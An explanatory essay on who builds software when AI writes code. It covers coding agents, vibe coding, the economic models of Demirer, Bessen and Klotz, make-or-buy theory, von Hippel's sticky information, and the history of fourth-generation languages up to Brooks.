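# Who builds software when AI writes the code: productivity, no-code tools and the evidence

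## Tools for making software, from spreadsheets to coding agents

A program is a set of instructions that a computer can run again on new inputs. A teacher's spreadsheet for working out grades is a program, and so is an e-mail rule that files invoices in a folder. By this definition, most people who write programs do some other job for a living. *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (Ko, Abraham and colleagues, 2011), a survey of research on such people, cited a projection that by 2012 the United States would have fewer than 3 million professional programmers and more than 55 million people using spreadsheets and databases at work, many of them writing formulas and queries. Companies have sold tools to this larger group since the 1960s, but using them has usually meant learning some kind of notation, if only spreadsheet formulas. With large language models, the AI systems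 behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, people can now get working code for many small programs by typing a request in ordinary English.

As a result, code now takes much less work to produce. This might allow people to build software who never could before, or it might mostly speed up existing programmers. The extra software might be useful, or it might go unused. The evidence on these tools bears on whether they lead to more builders and more useful software, and the answer depends a good deal on who counts as a builder and what counts as useful.

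### Who counts as a programmer

A professional programmer is paid to write and maintain software. An end-user programmer makes software, including spreadsheets and scripts, to help with work or a task that is not itself programming. Ko and colleagues define the two slightly differently, by the author's intent. For them, professional programming aims at code for other people to use, and end-user programming aims at a result the author wants. An expert who writes a quick script to track down a bug is therefore doing end-user programming, while an accountant could be doing either, depending on whether the spreadsheet tracks a family loan or runs the whole department's tax preparation. They also treat the difference as a matter of degree, since nothing clearly separates a program for five people from a program for fifty. As the number of users grows, the author has to plan more for other people's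 uses and mistakes.

Companies usually call an end-user programmer who builds applications a "citizen developer", a term that the research and advisory firm Gartner promotes. ITPro's *Gartner*, a news item on the firm's forecasts for 2014, quoted a definition that placed these people "outside of the scope of enterprise IT and its governance". Gartner now defines a citizen developer as an employee outside the IT department who builds with tools "not actively forbidden" by IT or the business. Its *Citizen Application Development Platforms Reviews and Ratings* describes the products in this market as tools for making "simple, noncritical applications".

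### From an idea to its users

An office of twenty people might ask for leave by e-mail, while a manager keeps the tally. Somebody then decides to make a tool to handle the requests and the tally.

The work starts with specifying, or deciding what the tool should do. In a tool for booking leave, an employee picks dates, the manager approves them, and the employee's leave balance goes down. The builder also has to decide whether people can take half-days or cancel approved leave, and who can see that a request was for sickness. Ko and colleagues found that professionals tend to make such requirements explicit, often by interviewing future users, while end-user programmers keep them in their heads and may discover them only while building.

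The next step is writing the code, followed by testing, which includes entering things the tool should reject, such as leave that ends before it begins. In review, a second person reads the code before it becomes part of the product. Release makes the tool available to its users. Maintenance covers everything after that, such as updating the tool when the leave policy changes, fixing a bug that appears in January when the balances reset, or finding someone to take over when the person who built the tool gets another job. Maintenance is easy to underestimate. Ko and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which professional developers spent more time testing and maintaining code than developing it.

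Programmers track changes to their code with version-control software, usually Git, and many share their work on GitHub, a website that stores code and its history. To follow the evidence, readers need to know the term "commit", which means a saved set of changes with a short description. Suppose staff using the leave tool ask for half-days. A programmer changes the form to offer a morning or an afternoon and saves that as one commit, then corrects the sum that works out each person's balance and saves that as another. If the new sum turns out to be wrong, the programmer can undo the second commit and keep the new form.

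The programmer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge both commits into the main copy of the tool. A colleague reads it, notices that public holidays still use up a day of allowance, asks for a fix, and merges the result. When half-days are ready for the office, the programmer publishes a release, version 1.1, with a note on what is new. GitHub's *About releases* defines a release as a deployable version of the software, packaged for a wider audience. One release may include dozens of pull requests, and a pull request may contain many commits.

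### The same tool, made five ways

In a spreadsheet, the manager can do the whole job alone. One sheet has a row for each request, another has each person's allowance, and a formula subtracts. The manager needs to know only the leave rules and how to write the formula. Release and review are informal. The manager puts the file on a shared drive, and the formulas are reviewed only if a colleague happens to look at them. Unless the manager prevents it, anyone who opens the file can read everyone's sick days and type over a balance. Ko and colleagues describe end-user programmers as overconfident in their testing and professionals as cautious. Spreadsheets also tend to outgrow their first purpose. A 1999 study cited in their survey found that typical corporate spreadsheets doubled in size and formula content every three years.

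Low-code platforms replace most handwritten code with visual parts. Forrester (2020), a market research firm, defined them as products for building applications with "visual, declarative techniques instead of programming", where "declarative" means that the builder states the result and leaves the steps to the system. No-code platforms are the same kind of product, but meant for use without any handwritten code. One product often serves as both. In Microsoft's Power Apps, a builder can set the colour of a list with a switch, or open a formula bar and write a rule for it in Power Fx, a language Microsoft modelled on Excel. The builder doesn't need a separate step to turn the code into a runnable program, and presses "publish" to choose which version the staff get. In Microsoft's beginner course, *Introduction to Power Apps*, learners build a working app from an Excel spreadsheet, so the manager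 could start from the existing file.

Building a leave-request tool may not be most of the work. Microsoft offers a ready-made one, *Leave Management*, as a preview not intended for production use, and its installation guide has seven steps. An administrator has to assign licences and create an environment with a database. The person installing the tool connects it to that database and to the company's chat, mail and user accounts, gives every employee a security role that governs whose requests they can see, and enters each person's hours of vacation, sick and unpaid leave. By default, the tool accepts leave for dates in the past, offers no way to cancel approved leave, and does not check the number of hours in a request. An office that wants any of this to work differently has to know about the defaults and change them. On a Microsoft forum, a user called Greg, who had installed an earlier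 leave-request sample, could not work out where the app kept its data. Someone replied that the requests went into "collections", which Greg had never heard of.

A programmer with autocomplete works in a code editor while an AI tool suggests the next lines. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, dates the first widely adopted tool of this kind to June 2022, when GitHub launched Copilot. The programmer might type a comment about rejecting a request whose end date comes before its start date, and Copilot proposes the code to do it. The programmer accepts the proposal, edits it or ignores it. The programmer still has to know the programming language, design the database, arrange log-ins, find a server for the software to run on, and see the change through review. The study therefore models autocomplete as a boost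 to writing lines of code, but not to any later stage.

A coding agent takes over more of the steps in making software. In *Agentic Engineering Patterns*, the programmer Willison (2026) defines these agents by their ability to run code as well as write it. An agent can therefore try the leave tool, hit an error and revise the code without a person stepping in each time. Well-known examples are Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Some programmers watch the agent and approve its edits, while others hand over a task and leave it to work alone. GitHub's agent, introduced in May 2025, can work unattended. A programmer assigns it a written request such as "add half-days", and it finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and opens a draft pull request, all on a machine in the cloud. Demirer and colleagues call the supervised mode "sync" and the unattended one "async", but acknowledge that the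 boundary is blurring, since the same product can often do both.

The person's remaining work is to describe the task well and judge the result. Judging it takes a programmer's knowledge, even when no person has written any of the code. In Demirer and colleagues' model, an agent's output has no value until a human reviews it, unless the tool is good enough that review is unnecessary.

Finally, prompt-to-app builders such as Replit and Lovable are web services that write and host an application from a written description. A manager types a paragraph about twenty staff, their allowances and who approves what, then tries the application and asks for changes. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) reports a claim by Replit's chief executive that 75% of the service's users never write a line of code. According to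 the paper, visual applications suit this method because a screen can be laborious to program but easy to check, since anyone can look at it and press the buttons.

A manager can check that a leave form works by using it, but can much less easily check whether a curious employee could reach a colleague's sickness record, because the screen looks the same either way. *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (Willison, 2025) lists risks for newcomers to watch for, and most are similarly hard to see, such as code that exposes passwords and access keys, private data that leaves the machine, and connections to paid services with no spending limit. Willison advises newcomers to ask someone more experienced before sharing what they have made. So a person can build software without learning to program, but someone still has to know what might go wrong.

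These kinds of products overlap. Microsoft's *Overview of the new Power Apps vibe experience (preview)* describes a prompt-to-app builder inside a low-code platform. The customer states a business need in plain language and gets a data model and a full app with generated code. This mode is not for production use, either.

### Vibe coding

The word "vibe" in that product name comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, who coined "vibe coding" in a post on X. O'Toole (2025), in *Word*, a message to a linguists' mailing list, dates the post to 2 February 2025. Karpathy described talking to an AI system by voice, accepting every change without reading it, and pasting error messages back in without comment until they went away. The phrase people remembered was "forget that the code even exists". Karpathy, a highly skilled programmer, was doing this for amusement and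 recommended it only for "throwaway weekend projects".

People soon began to use the term "vibe coding" for any programming with AI help, and its definition is still unsettled. Thorgeirsson and colleagues report that Google's cloud documentation allows for a version in which the user understands and refines the code. *Vibe Coding* (Fowler, 2026), an entry by a veteran writer on software design, argues for keeping the narrow meaning, and uses "agentic programming" for professionals who let AI write everything but still care about the code and review it. The narrow meaning is more useful for reading evidence, so here vibe coding means making software by telling an AI what is wanted and judging the result by how it behaves, with little or no reading of the code. A manager using Lovable is almost always vibe coding. A programmer using a coding agent may or may not be, and an outsider could not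 tell from the finished product.

In 2025, Willison insisted on never committing code that they could not explain to somebody else. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admitted to no longer reviewing every line that agents wrote, even for production software, and to feeling guilty about it. Willison compares this to relying on another team's work in a large company, where nobody reads all the code either, but concedes that an agent, unlike a team, has no professional reputation to lose.

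### Four things called productivity

Claims that AI makes programmers more productive, or turns everyone into one, can rest on any of four quantities, which need not move together.

Time per task is how long one defined piece of work takes, such as adding half-days to the leave tool. Researchers can measure it cleanly by giving the same task to people with and without AI and timing them. They usually stop timing when the code works, so the measure leaves out the wait for a colleague's review and later maintenance.

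The amount of code, measured in lines, commits or pull requests, is the easiest thing to count because Git logs it automatically, but it is a poor guide to anything else when AI writes the code. Willison notes that a hundred commits, good documentation and thorough tests used to be a sign that somebody had taken care over a project, but an agent can now help produce all of that in half an hour.

Finished software means releases, or new apps in a store. It is closer to what people care about, but a release may have no users. Demirer and colleagues followed developers' work from lines of code to releases and found that the gain from AI shrank at every step. They then counted app store ratings and downloads as signs of use.

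Those counts are proxies for value to users, the hardest of the four to observe, and they do not work for something like the leave tool, which nobody downloads from a store and whose spreadsheet version has no commits. Demirer and colleagues exclude Replit and Lovable from their analysis because those services mainly serve people who are not developers, and they acknowledge that their data do not cover software for internal use. So the newcomers who might start building software because AI makes code easier to produce are largely missing from one of the most detailed records of how AI affects software.

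As a hypothetical example, suppose each of the twenty employees asks for leave six times a year, and each request takes the manager ten minutes by e-mail or two minutes with a tool. The tool then saves sixteen hours a year. If it takes forty hours to build, saving that much time takes two and a half years, and a sensible manager sticks with e-mail. If AI cuts the building time to four hours, the tool saves that much in three months. But if it also needs an hour and a half of fixing every month, the fixing takes eighteen hours a year, which is more than the tool saves, so the office would be better off without it even if building it took no time.

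## What economic theory predicts when software becomes cheaper to make

If AI cuts the work of building a tool for handling leave requests from forty hours to four, some offices that would have stuck with e-mail will build one. Economists have methods for reasoning about the size of this effect, though they developed them mostly for cloth, steel and factory equipment. The predictions depend mainly on how strongly customers respond to a lower price, how much of the work AI leaves to people, and how much upkeep a finished program needs, and small changes in these factors can reverse the predictions.

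### How much more software people would want

The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which the quantity people buy rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose customers buy 1,000 copies of a program at $100 each, spending $100,000 in all, and the price then halves. With an elasticity of 1.5, the quantity rises by a factor of 2 to the power of 1.5, to about 2,830 copies. At $50 each, customers spend about $141,000, 41% more than before. With an elasticity of 0.5, the quantity rises only 1.41 times, and spending falls by 29%, to about $71,000. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the quantity doubles and spending doesn't change.

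If the price halved because each programmer now produces twice as much, programmers work 1.41 times the hours to make 2.83 times the software. So a technology that halves the labour in each program increases total programming hours when the elasticity of demand is above 1 and reduces them when it is below 1.

*Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) examines two centuries of data on the US textile, steel and car industries. Jobs in these industries grew alongside productivity for decades, then shrank while productivity kept rising. Bessen argues that demand was highly elastic at first and later became satiated. In the nineteenth century, machines removed most of the labour from each yard of cloth, the price fell sharply, and people bought so much more that employment grew. By the middle of the twentieth century, people already had plenty of clothes, and cheaper cloth brought in few extra sales.

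Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, argues that software is still in the elastic phase. US software output, adjusted for price changes, has grown about 9.3% a year. Output per developer grew 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. If output grows at 9.3% and output per developer at 6.0%, the number of developers has to rise by about 3% a year.

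These figures are consistent with elastic demand but don't measure it. Smartphones and cloud computing gave people new reasons to want software, which would have raised sales even at constant prices. The evidence of faster productivity growth comes from three years of data, and Bessen calls it "only suggestive". Bessen says the pattern could end if customers run out of uses for new or better software, as they did for cloth, or if software stops needing human labour. Bessen expects neither soon because people still have to design products and verify that they work.

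All of this assumes that lower costs lead to lower prices for customers. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, a conceptual study of business software, expects vendors to put most of their savings into new features instead. Better products can also raise demand, so Bessen's argument may still hold, but the simple calculation with a halved price would not. Elasticity also describes only the total amount of software, not who writes it. If the quantity triples, professionals might write all the extra programs, or accountants and office managers might write most of them.

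### The stages that AI does not speed up

For the price of software to halve, the whole job must cost about half as much, and writing code is only part of the job. A reviewer with time to read one version of a half-day feature gains nothing from ten versions. Demirer and colleagues formalize this in a model with six stages: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage after the first combines the previous stage's output with new work, all of which people do when there is no AI.

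Suppose AI multiplies output at one stage by A, and effort at the next stage stays the same. Output at the next stage then grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ (theta) measures how strongly a stage's output depends on input from the previous stage. For small changes, 1% more of that input yields θ% more output. σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, plentiful code can largely make up for scarce reviewing. If σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output, and as σ approaches zero, extra code adds almost nothing.

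Demirer and colleagues chose θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, the values that best matched the gains they had measured among developers who adopted autocomplete. Those developers wrote 3.28 times as many lines of code as before. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3, so the formula gives (0.75 × 3.28⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3) = 1.54 times as many files. The 1.54 then becomes the A for the next stage, and the calculation repeats at each stage up to releases.

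| Stage | Gain from 3.28 times the code | Gain from unlimited code |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 20% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 9.5% |

Unlimited code barely helps because 3.28 times the code is already close to the ceiling. As A grows, the term containing A shrinks towards zero, leaving only 1 − θ, the effort that hasn't changed. Most of the loss happens at the first step, where a 228% gain shrinks to 54%.

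The result depends heavily on σ. If σ were 1 and θ stayed at 0.75, the same 3.28 times as much code would yield about 33% more releases, with no ceiling. Demirer and colleagues also calculate that, for a single step with θ at 0.5, unlimited input raises output by at most 26% if σ is 0.25, 100% if it is 0.5 and 700% if it is 0.75.

A tool that also helps at later stages avoids part of this loss, because its gains pass through fewer steps. With the fitted values, doubling lines of code yields about 8% more releases, while doubling pull requests yields about 25%. In the model, autocomplete directly affects only lines of code, supervised agents also give some help up to the pull request stage, and unattended agents produce pull requests outright. When Demirer and colleagues applied the autocomplete values to supervised agents, as if those agents also affected only lines of code, the model underpredicted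 the gains in files, commits and pull requests by about two thirds. They would expect this if agents were helping directly at those stages.

Demirer and colleagues call the model "highly stylized" and treat the fitted values as suggestive. They assume that θ and σ are the same at every stage, which is convenient but hard to believe, since turning lines of code into files has little in common with deciding that a product is ready for release. They also hold people's effort fixed at the later stages, though they acknowledge that developers would in practice reallocate their time. A programmer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

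*Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, an interactive model from the AI evaluation group METR, lets researchers shift time between coding and other work. If they end up producing eight times as much code, their overall gain is about 2.8 times, almost regardless of σ. When σ is low, researchers move hours out of coding, so to reach eight times the output AI must have made each remaining hour more than eight times as productive, which offsets the tighter bottleneck. The two effects cancel because the multiple is about eight and because the model concerns the value of a researcher's work, with no release stages. The model shows that a low σ doesn't by itself reduce large coding gains to a tiny overall effect. How much of the loss remains depends on whether people can move to the work that is limiting output.

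If the 9% figure is right for autocomplete, the predicted effect on demand is much smaller. If the same staff produce 9% more releases, the labour cost of each falls by about 8%. If prices fall by the same proportion, a demand elasticity of 1.5 implies 14% more software and about 4% more spending.

### Building a tool or paying for one

Cheaper coding helps customers as well as software companies, so some customers may stop buying a product and make their own. Economists call this choice the make-or-buy decision. Klotz traces it to Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets can coordinate economic activity through prices. He answered that using the market has costs, such as finding a supplier and agreeing a contract, and that a firm does the work itself when organising it internally costs less.

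Oliver Williamson later identified three features of a deal that determine whether a firm should make something or buy it: how specialised the investment is to that relationship, how hard the contract is to write and monitor, and how often the deal recurs. Suppose a clinic pays a supplier to write a rota system around its own odd shift rules. Nobody else wants the system, and the clinic can't easily replace it, so the supplier can demand a higher price at renewal. The theory therefore implies that firms should make unusual software in-house and buy the ordinary kind. Klotz cites a 2009 review of 191 articles on outsourcing computer systems, which found that specialisation was among the most consistent predictors of what firms chose. AI makes custom code cheaper, so it should become worthwhile to build less specialised software in-house too.

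*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) compares the costs of buying software with the costs of building it. The costs of buying are the subscription, connecting the product to other systems, administering it, and being locked in to the supplier. The costs of building are the initial work, checking it, moving the data across, hosting, maintenance, and the expected cost of failure, which is the chance of a failure times the damage it would do. The paper defines the "software substitution frontier" as the functions that customers could build and maintain to an acceptable standard for less than the price of buying them. Customers have to replace only the functions they use, so a company that uses a professional image editor only to crop pictures, remove backgrounds and export files has to build only those three.

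Whether building software saves money can depend on one extra hour of upkeep a month, as in this invented example. An office of twenty pays $25 a month per person for a project tracker, or $12,000 over 24 months. Over the same period, a home-built tracker would cost $3,200 to set up, including checking it and transferring old data, $1,200 to host, and $1,000 in expected losses from failures, for instance a one-in-ten chance of losing $10,000 worth of work. That makes $5,400 before upkeep. At $80 an hour, three hours of upkeep a month adds $5,760, for a total of $11,160, and the office saves $840 by building. Four hours a month adds $7,680, for a total of $13,080, and the office loses $1,080.

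Building the tracker and subscribing cost the same when upkeep takes a little under three and a half hours a month. Each extra monthly hour adds $1,920 to the cost of building over the two years, or 60% of the whole set-up cost. If agents cut the set-up cost to zero, building would be cheaper at four hours of upkeep but still more expensive above about five. Building compares better in larger offices, because the subscription cost grows with every employee and most of the cost of building does not. With four hours of upkeep, building would be slightly cheaper for an office of 22, but would cost an office of ten more than twice as much as the subscription. The example leaves out the costs of administering the bought product and being locked in to it, which would favour building, and it assumes that the office has someone who can do the upkeep.

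Upkeep is usually a large share of a system's lifetime cost. Klotz reports a common estimate of 60% to 80% for operating, maintaining, improving and eventually retiring a system. In the example, upkeep and hosting make up 62% of the cost at three hours a month and 68% at four. Klotz calls the estimate a heuristic and cites works from 1980 to 2002 for it, so it may not hold for software that agents maintain. Klotz expects agents to take over some of the routine work, but thinks that quality checks, security and adapting the software to new requirements will still take a lot of people's time. Malo and colleagues likewise leave open whether more capable agents lower the costs of checking, maintenance and failure as well as the cost of the first version.

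Software vendors can use the same AI agents as their customers, and can spread the cost of a fix across all of them. If an hour's work on a bug costs $80, a vendor with 500 customers spends 16 cents per customer, while an office that fixes its own software pays the full $80. Klotz therefore expects AI's effect on whether firms build or buy to vary by type of software. Building becomes most attractive for simple utilities and for custom applications that set a firm apart from its competitors. Regulated and mission-critical systems mostly stay with vendors, which have spent years on certification and audits, because a firm that builds its own system is responsible for its failures. A firm that builds also comes to depend on its AI supplier, but Klotz thinks switching AI suppliers is easier than leaving a software vendor because the firm keeps its code.

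A firm can also decide neither to build nor to buy. The leave tool saves a manager sixteen hours a year, worth $2,560 over two years even at $80 an hour, so the office would lose money by spending $11,000 or $12,000 on it either way. The same is probably true of many small tasks. When AI lowers the cost of building a tool below the value of doing one of these tasks better, the firm gets a new program and no vendor loses a sale. Malo and colleagues point out that a believable threat to build a replacement could push a vendor to lower its price before any customer builds one or cancels.

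### What the user knows and the supplier doesn't

The cost comparison leaves out what a supplier must spend to learn the customer's needs. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra spending needed to move it to a particular place in a form a particular person can use. For example, the manager of the twenty-person office may know that two people from the accounts team must never be away together at the end of the month. Nobody has written this down, and the manager may not think to mention it until the software approves leave for both.

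Von Hippel gives several reasons why information is "sticky", or costly to transfer. Some of it is tacit, meaning that people act on rules they couldn't state. Sometimes there is too much to hand over, because nobody knows in advance which details will matter. Sometimes the recipient lacks the background to use it. As evidence of the cost, von Hippel cites a 1977 study by David Teece of 26 projects that moved technology from one country to another. Transferring know-how accounted for 2% to 59% of a project's total cost, and 19% on average, even though both sides were cooperating.

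Von Hippel argues that when the information needed to solve a problem is hard to move, people tend to solve the problem where the information is. Software draws on two kinds of this "sticky" information, the user's knowledge of the need and the developer's knowledge of how to meet it, so the work moves back and forth between user and developer. The user describes what they want, the developer makes a prototype, the user tries it and finds that the description was wrong, and the cycle repeats. Von Hippel describes a study of 27 breakdowns in machines that assembled circuit boards. Engineers drove two to three hours between the factory and their laboratory to diagnose the faults, and the work changed location about twice per problem on average and as many as seven times.

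Von Hippel (1998), in *Economics of Product Development by Users*, accepts that specialists get better at a type of problem by solving many of them, which is a reason to hand the work to them. But the cost of passing on information is a reason for users to do the work themselves, and so are agency costs, which arise because a supplier's interests differ from the customer's. For example, a supplier may prefer a design that it can resell.

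Suppliers can package their own knowledge into a toolkit that lets users design for themselves. This makes sense when the supplier's knowledge is needed repeatedly and each user's is needed only once. A company can put what it knows about databases and forms into a product once and sell it to thousands of offices, but it would have to learn the rule about the accounts team afresh for every office. Von Hippel used this argument in 1994 to explain why software producers were offering customers tools to solve their own problems. Prompt-to-app builders extend the approach by packaging much of the knowledge needed for programming and letting users draw on it in ordinary English. The loop that required the engineers to drive for several hours can take a few minutes.

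Klotz warns that AI handles tacit, shifting or contradictory requirements badly. The warning applies well to an IT department that asks an agent to build something for another team, since the department has to get the requirements out of that team first. It applies less to a manager who builds the tool personally, because the manager can reject a wrong version without putting the rule into words. The bottleneck model may also fit this manager poorly, since someone making a tool for one office may skip pull requests and releases.

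The user still has to recognise a wrong answer. Malo and colleagues describe a case in which a physicist supervised an agent writing scientific software. The code passed its numerical tests, but the physicist noticed that one of the calculations was physically invalid. An agent could have delivered the same code, with the same passing tests, to someone without that training. Knowing physics would not have helped with the hard-to-see security risks that Willison lists for newcomers, though, and the supplier still holds the sticky knowledge about those.

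## Earlier attempts to let people build software without programmers

When von Hippel wrote in 1994 about giving customers the tools to solve their own problems, software suppliers had been trying to do so for more than thirty years. Most of their products ended up being used mainly by professional programmers. The big exception was the spreadsheet, which spread to almost every office although hardly anyone marketed it as a way to program.

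### COBOL and report generators

In the 1950s, most business programs were written in assembly language, where each line corresponds roughly to one instruction for the machine. In 1959, a committee of computer makers and US government agencies began work on COBOL, a business programming language that reads like stilted English. A payroll program might contain the line "MULTIPLY HOURS BY RATE GIVING PAY". The designers wanted managers to be able to read such programs, and enthusiasts hoped managers might write them too.

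Anyone can read that line, but it is a tiny part of the program. The rest describes the layout of each file, opens the files, reads one employee's record after another, and deals with cases such as a time sheet for someone who has left the company. Writing all that takes training, even though the words are English. COBOL became very successful among professional programmers. In a 1991 history of programming tools, the consultant Clarke credits languages of COBOL's generation with much higher productivity than assembly language and says they required less skill. Clarke also reports a common view that programmers wrote about as many lines a day as before, so the gain came from each line doing more. COBOL therefore made programmers faster and probably made it easier to become one, but a payroll department still needed programmers.

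Report generators had a narrower aim. With IBM's Report Program Generator, from around 1960, users filled in forms describing the input file, the calculations and the layout of the printed page. The product supplied the order of the steps, because nearly all reports are produced by reading records, adding them up and printing totals. Users had much less to specify, but they could make only the kind of program that IBM had foreseen.

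### Fourth-generation languages

By 1980, companies wanted far more programs than their data-processing departments could write. *'Programming' by End Users* (1981), an issue of the trade newsletter EDP Analyzer, described large and small firms dealing with the shortage by installing "data management systems" that let staff produce their own queries, reports and sometimes complete applications. The firms were already reporting impressive benefits, and the newsletter said that people who called this the way of the future could be right. *End Users as Application Developers* expressed the hope that cutting out the programmer as "middle man" would relieve the department of maintenance as well as new work.

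*Application development without programmers* (Martin, 1982) gave the movement its slogan. Martin also popularised the term "fourth-generation language", or 4GL, for a language in which the user states the wanted result and the system works out the steps. He argued that computers were multiplying much faster than programmers, and that many computers would therefore have to be used without programmers. In FOCUS, a leading 4GL, a user could write a few lines to name the leave file, add up the days and group them by department. A COBOL programmer would have had to describe the file, sort it, keep a running total and detect each change of department.

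Martin's slogan assumed that users would take up the languages. *Fourth Generation Languages and End Users*, a later study of seven organisations, found that very few end users directly used any 4GL. Data-processing managers had not considered end users when choosing one, and most were not encouraging them to get involved. The study also found that 4GLs had generally raised the standing of the data-processing departments, so the products were useful to the people whom Martin's title proposed to do without. Seven organisations are too few to settle the matter, and companies that sold computer time to business departments may have looked quite different.

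Part of the explanation is that the label covered very different products. Schussel (1988), in *A Perspective on the Application of Fourth Generation Languages*, sorted them into five categories. One contained languages meant to replace COBOL for people who already knew how to program. Another contained query and reporting packages, which were good at retrieving information from existing databases but unsuitable for changing it. Someone could have used such a package to find out how many days of leave each department had taken, but not to book a day off.

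When users did build whole systems, they had professional help. EDP Analyzer (1983) described a company whose attempt to replace an account analysis system had failed at the usual first step, writing detailed specifications. The company's Information Center, an internal office that supported staff who did their own computing, then assigned several consultants to help the users build the replacement themselves in FOCUS. The data-processing department had already written a utility that copied live data to a separate computer within a day, and another that handled large amounts of printed output. The users could build a system they couldn't specify in advance, as von Hippel's account of sticky information would predict, but professionals still handled data access and much of the teaching.

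*The Management of End User Computing* (Rockart and Flannery, 1981) was the most influential attempt to work out who these users were. The 1983 journal version sorted them into six types, from people who only picked options from a menu to professional programmers, and argued that each type needed different training, support and control. One type, "functional support personnel", worked in a department such as finance or marketing and spent most of their time programming and helping colleagues with computers, without having the job title of programmer. This type matters most here because a firm could truthfully report that its finance department built its own software when one or two people there built nearly all of it.

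### Testing the productivity claims

Butler Cox's *The Effective Use of System Building Tools* (1985), a consultancy's report to its corporate members, included the claim that tools such as FOCUS could build systems 4 to 20 times as fast as COBOL or IBM's PL/1. The report drew on focus groups, interviews and published case histories. Green (1984), in *Productivity in the Forth Generation*, reported a "severalfold" increase based on interviews about six projects, all chosen as success stories. Six successes can show that a large gain is possible, but not how many other firms bought the same product and gained nothing. Horowitz, Kemper and Narasimha, in *An Analysis of Application Generators*, also discussed claims of very large gains, but specifically for business applications that mostly store and retrieve data.

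INPUT's 1985 market research report *Fourth Generation Languages Update*, subtitled "Potential Unrealized", called the claims for these languages "all too familiar" to anyone who knew the history of programming languages.

A fairer test is to build the same application in both kinds of language. *Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development* (Misra and Jalics, 1988) compared versions of one application in COBOL and in two products sold as fourth-generation tools for personal computers, dBase III and PC/Focus. The programs in the newer tools were 29% to 39% shorter. Development took about 15% less time in dBase III than in COBOL, but about 90% more in PC/Focus. COBOL also performed clearly better. PC/Focus was the personal-computer version of FOCUS, a product family for which consultants were passing on claims of fourfold to twentyfold gains.

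Information Builders, the maker of PC/Focus, disputed this. Writing on its behalf in *Comments, with reply on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*, Sheidler (1988) said that Misra and Jalics had made incorrect statements about the product, and offered a complete 31-line solution to a problem they had said needed a roundabout approach. Misra and Jalics replied that they had tried the program and it did not work. Mresse (1988), in *Comments, with reply, on 'Third-generation versus fourth-generation software development'*, questioned the experiment's setup and rejected the inference that 4GLs were unnecessary. Misra and Jalics answered that they had never said so, but would not accept a tool as fourth-generation merely because it was labelled that way.

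The critics had a point about the setup. With one application and three tools, the result may depend on how well the builders knew each tool and how well it suited the application. Two other comparisons from the late 1980s, by Matos and Jalics and by Verner and Tate, were much more favorable to 4GLs. In one, the 4GL programs were 11 to 22 times smaller than the COBOL ones, and in the other, the work took a quarter to a fifth of the effort. The results vary so widely that an average would mean little. They fit the view that a 4GL saves a lot of work on the tasks it was designed for and can add work on others.

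Harel and McLean's *The Effects of Using a Nonprocedural Computer Language on Programmer Productivity* (1985) compared a 4GL with COBOL three years before Misra and Jalics did. It too was about the productivity of programmers. Anyone who can write the COBOL version of a system can already program, so such comparisons don't show whether an accountant could have built it with either tool.

Studies of less experienced people found that describing the result they want is not always easier than describing the steps to get it. Soloway, Bonar and Ehrlich (1983) cite an experiment in which novices wrote difficult database queries more accurately when the query language made them spell out more of the procedure. *A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval* (Jarke, Turner and colleagues, 1983) compared English with a formal query language for retrieving data from a real database. The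 formal language did better on a variety of measures, although English took less effort to use. Computers of the time understood English very badly, so the result is weak evidence of what an AI system can do with a request today.

### Brooks on why the gains were limited

*No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) gives a general argument for expecting disappointment. Brooks, who had managed the development of a huge operating system at IBM, divided the work of building software into two parts. The essential part is working out what the software has to be, meaning its data, the relationships among them, and the procedures that use them. The accidental part, in the sense of incidental, is expressing this in a programming language and making it run within the machine's limits of memory and speed. In the leave tool, deciding what happens to an employee's balance when approved leave is cancelled is essential,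 because someone has to do it whatever language the tool is in, while getting the brackets right in a formula is accidental.

Brooks believed that the hard part of building software was specifying, designing and testing its "conceptual construct". Past breakthroughs such as high-level languages had worked by removing accidental difficulties, and each one left less for the next to remove. If accidental work is a share *a* of the total, removing all of it makes the job 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. The job goes twice as fast when *a* is a half, and a tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine-tenths. Brooks thought the true share was lower, and concluded that no single development promised a tenfold improvement in productivity within ten years.

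The leave tool becomes worth building when the work falls tenfold, from forty hours to four. By Brooks's reasoning, AI could achieve this only if at least thirty-six of the forty hours went on accidental work, or if it also took over some of the essential work. Similarly, in Demirer and colleagues' model of stages, people's effort at the later stages limits what extra code can achieve.

Brooks's calculation applies to someone who could already do the job. For a manager who can't program, the accidental work is a barrier to starting, and removing it lets the manager build tools for the first time, a gain that can't be expressed as a percentage. A technology could therefore fall well short of Brooks's tenfold test among professionals and still greatly increase the number of people who make software. Brooks saw this possibility, and suggested that the most powerful strategy for many organisations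 was to give people who knew nothing about computers good general-purpose programs, such as spreadsheets, and let them work on their own.

### Spreadsheets and their errors

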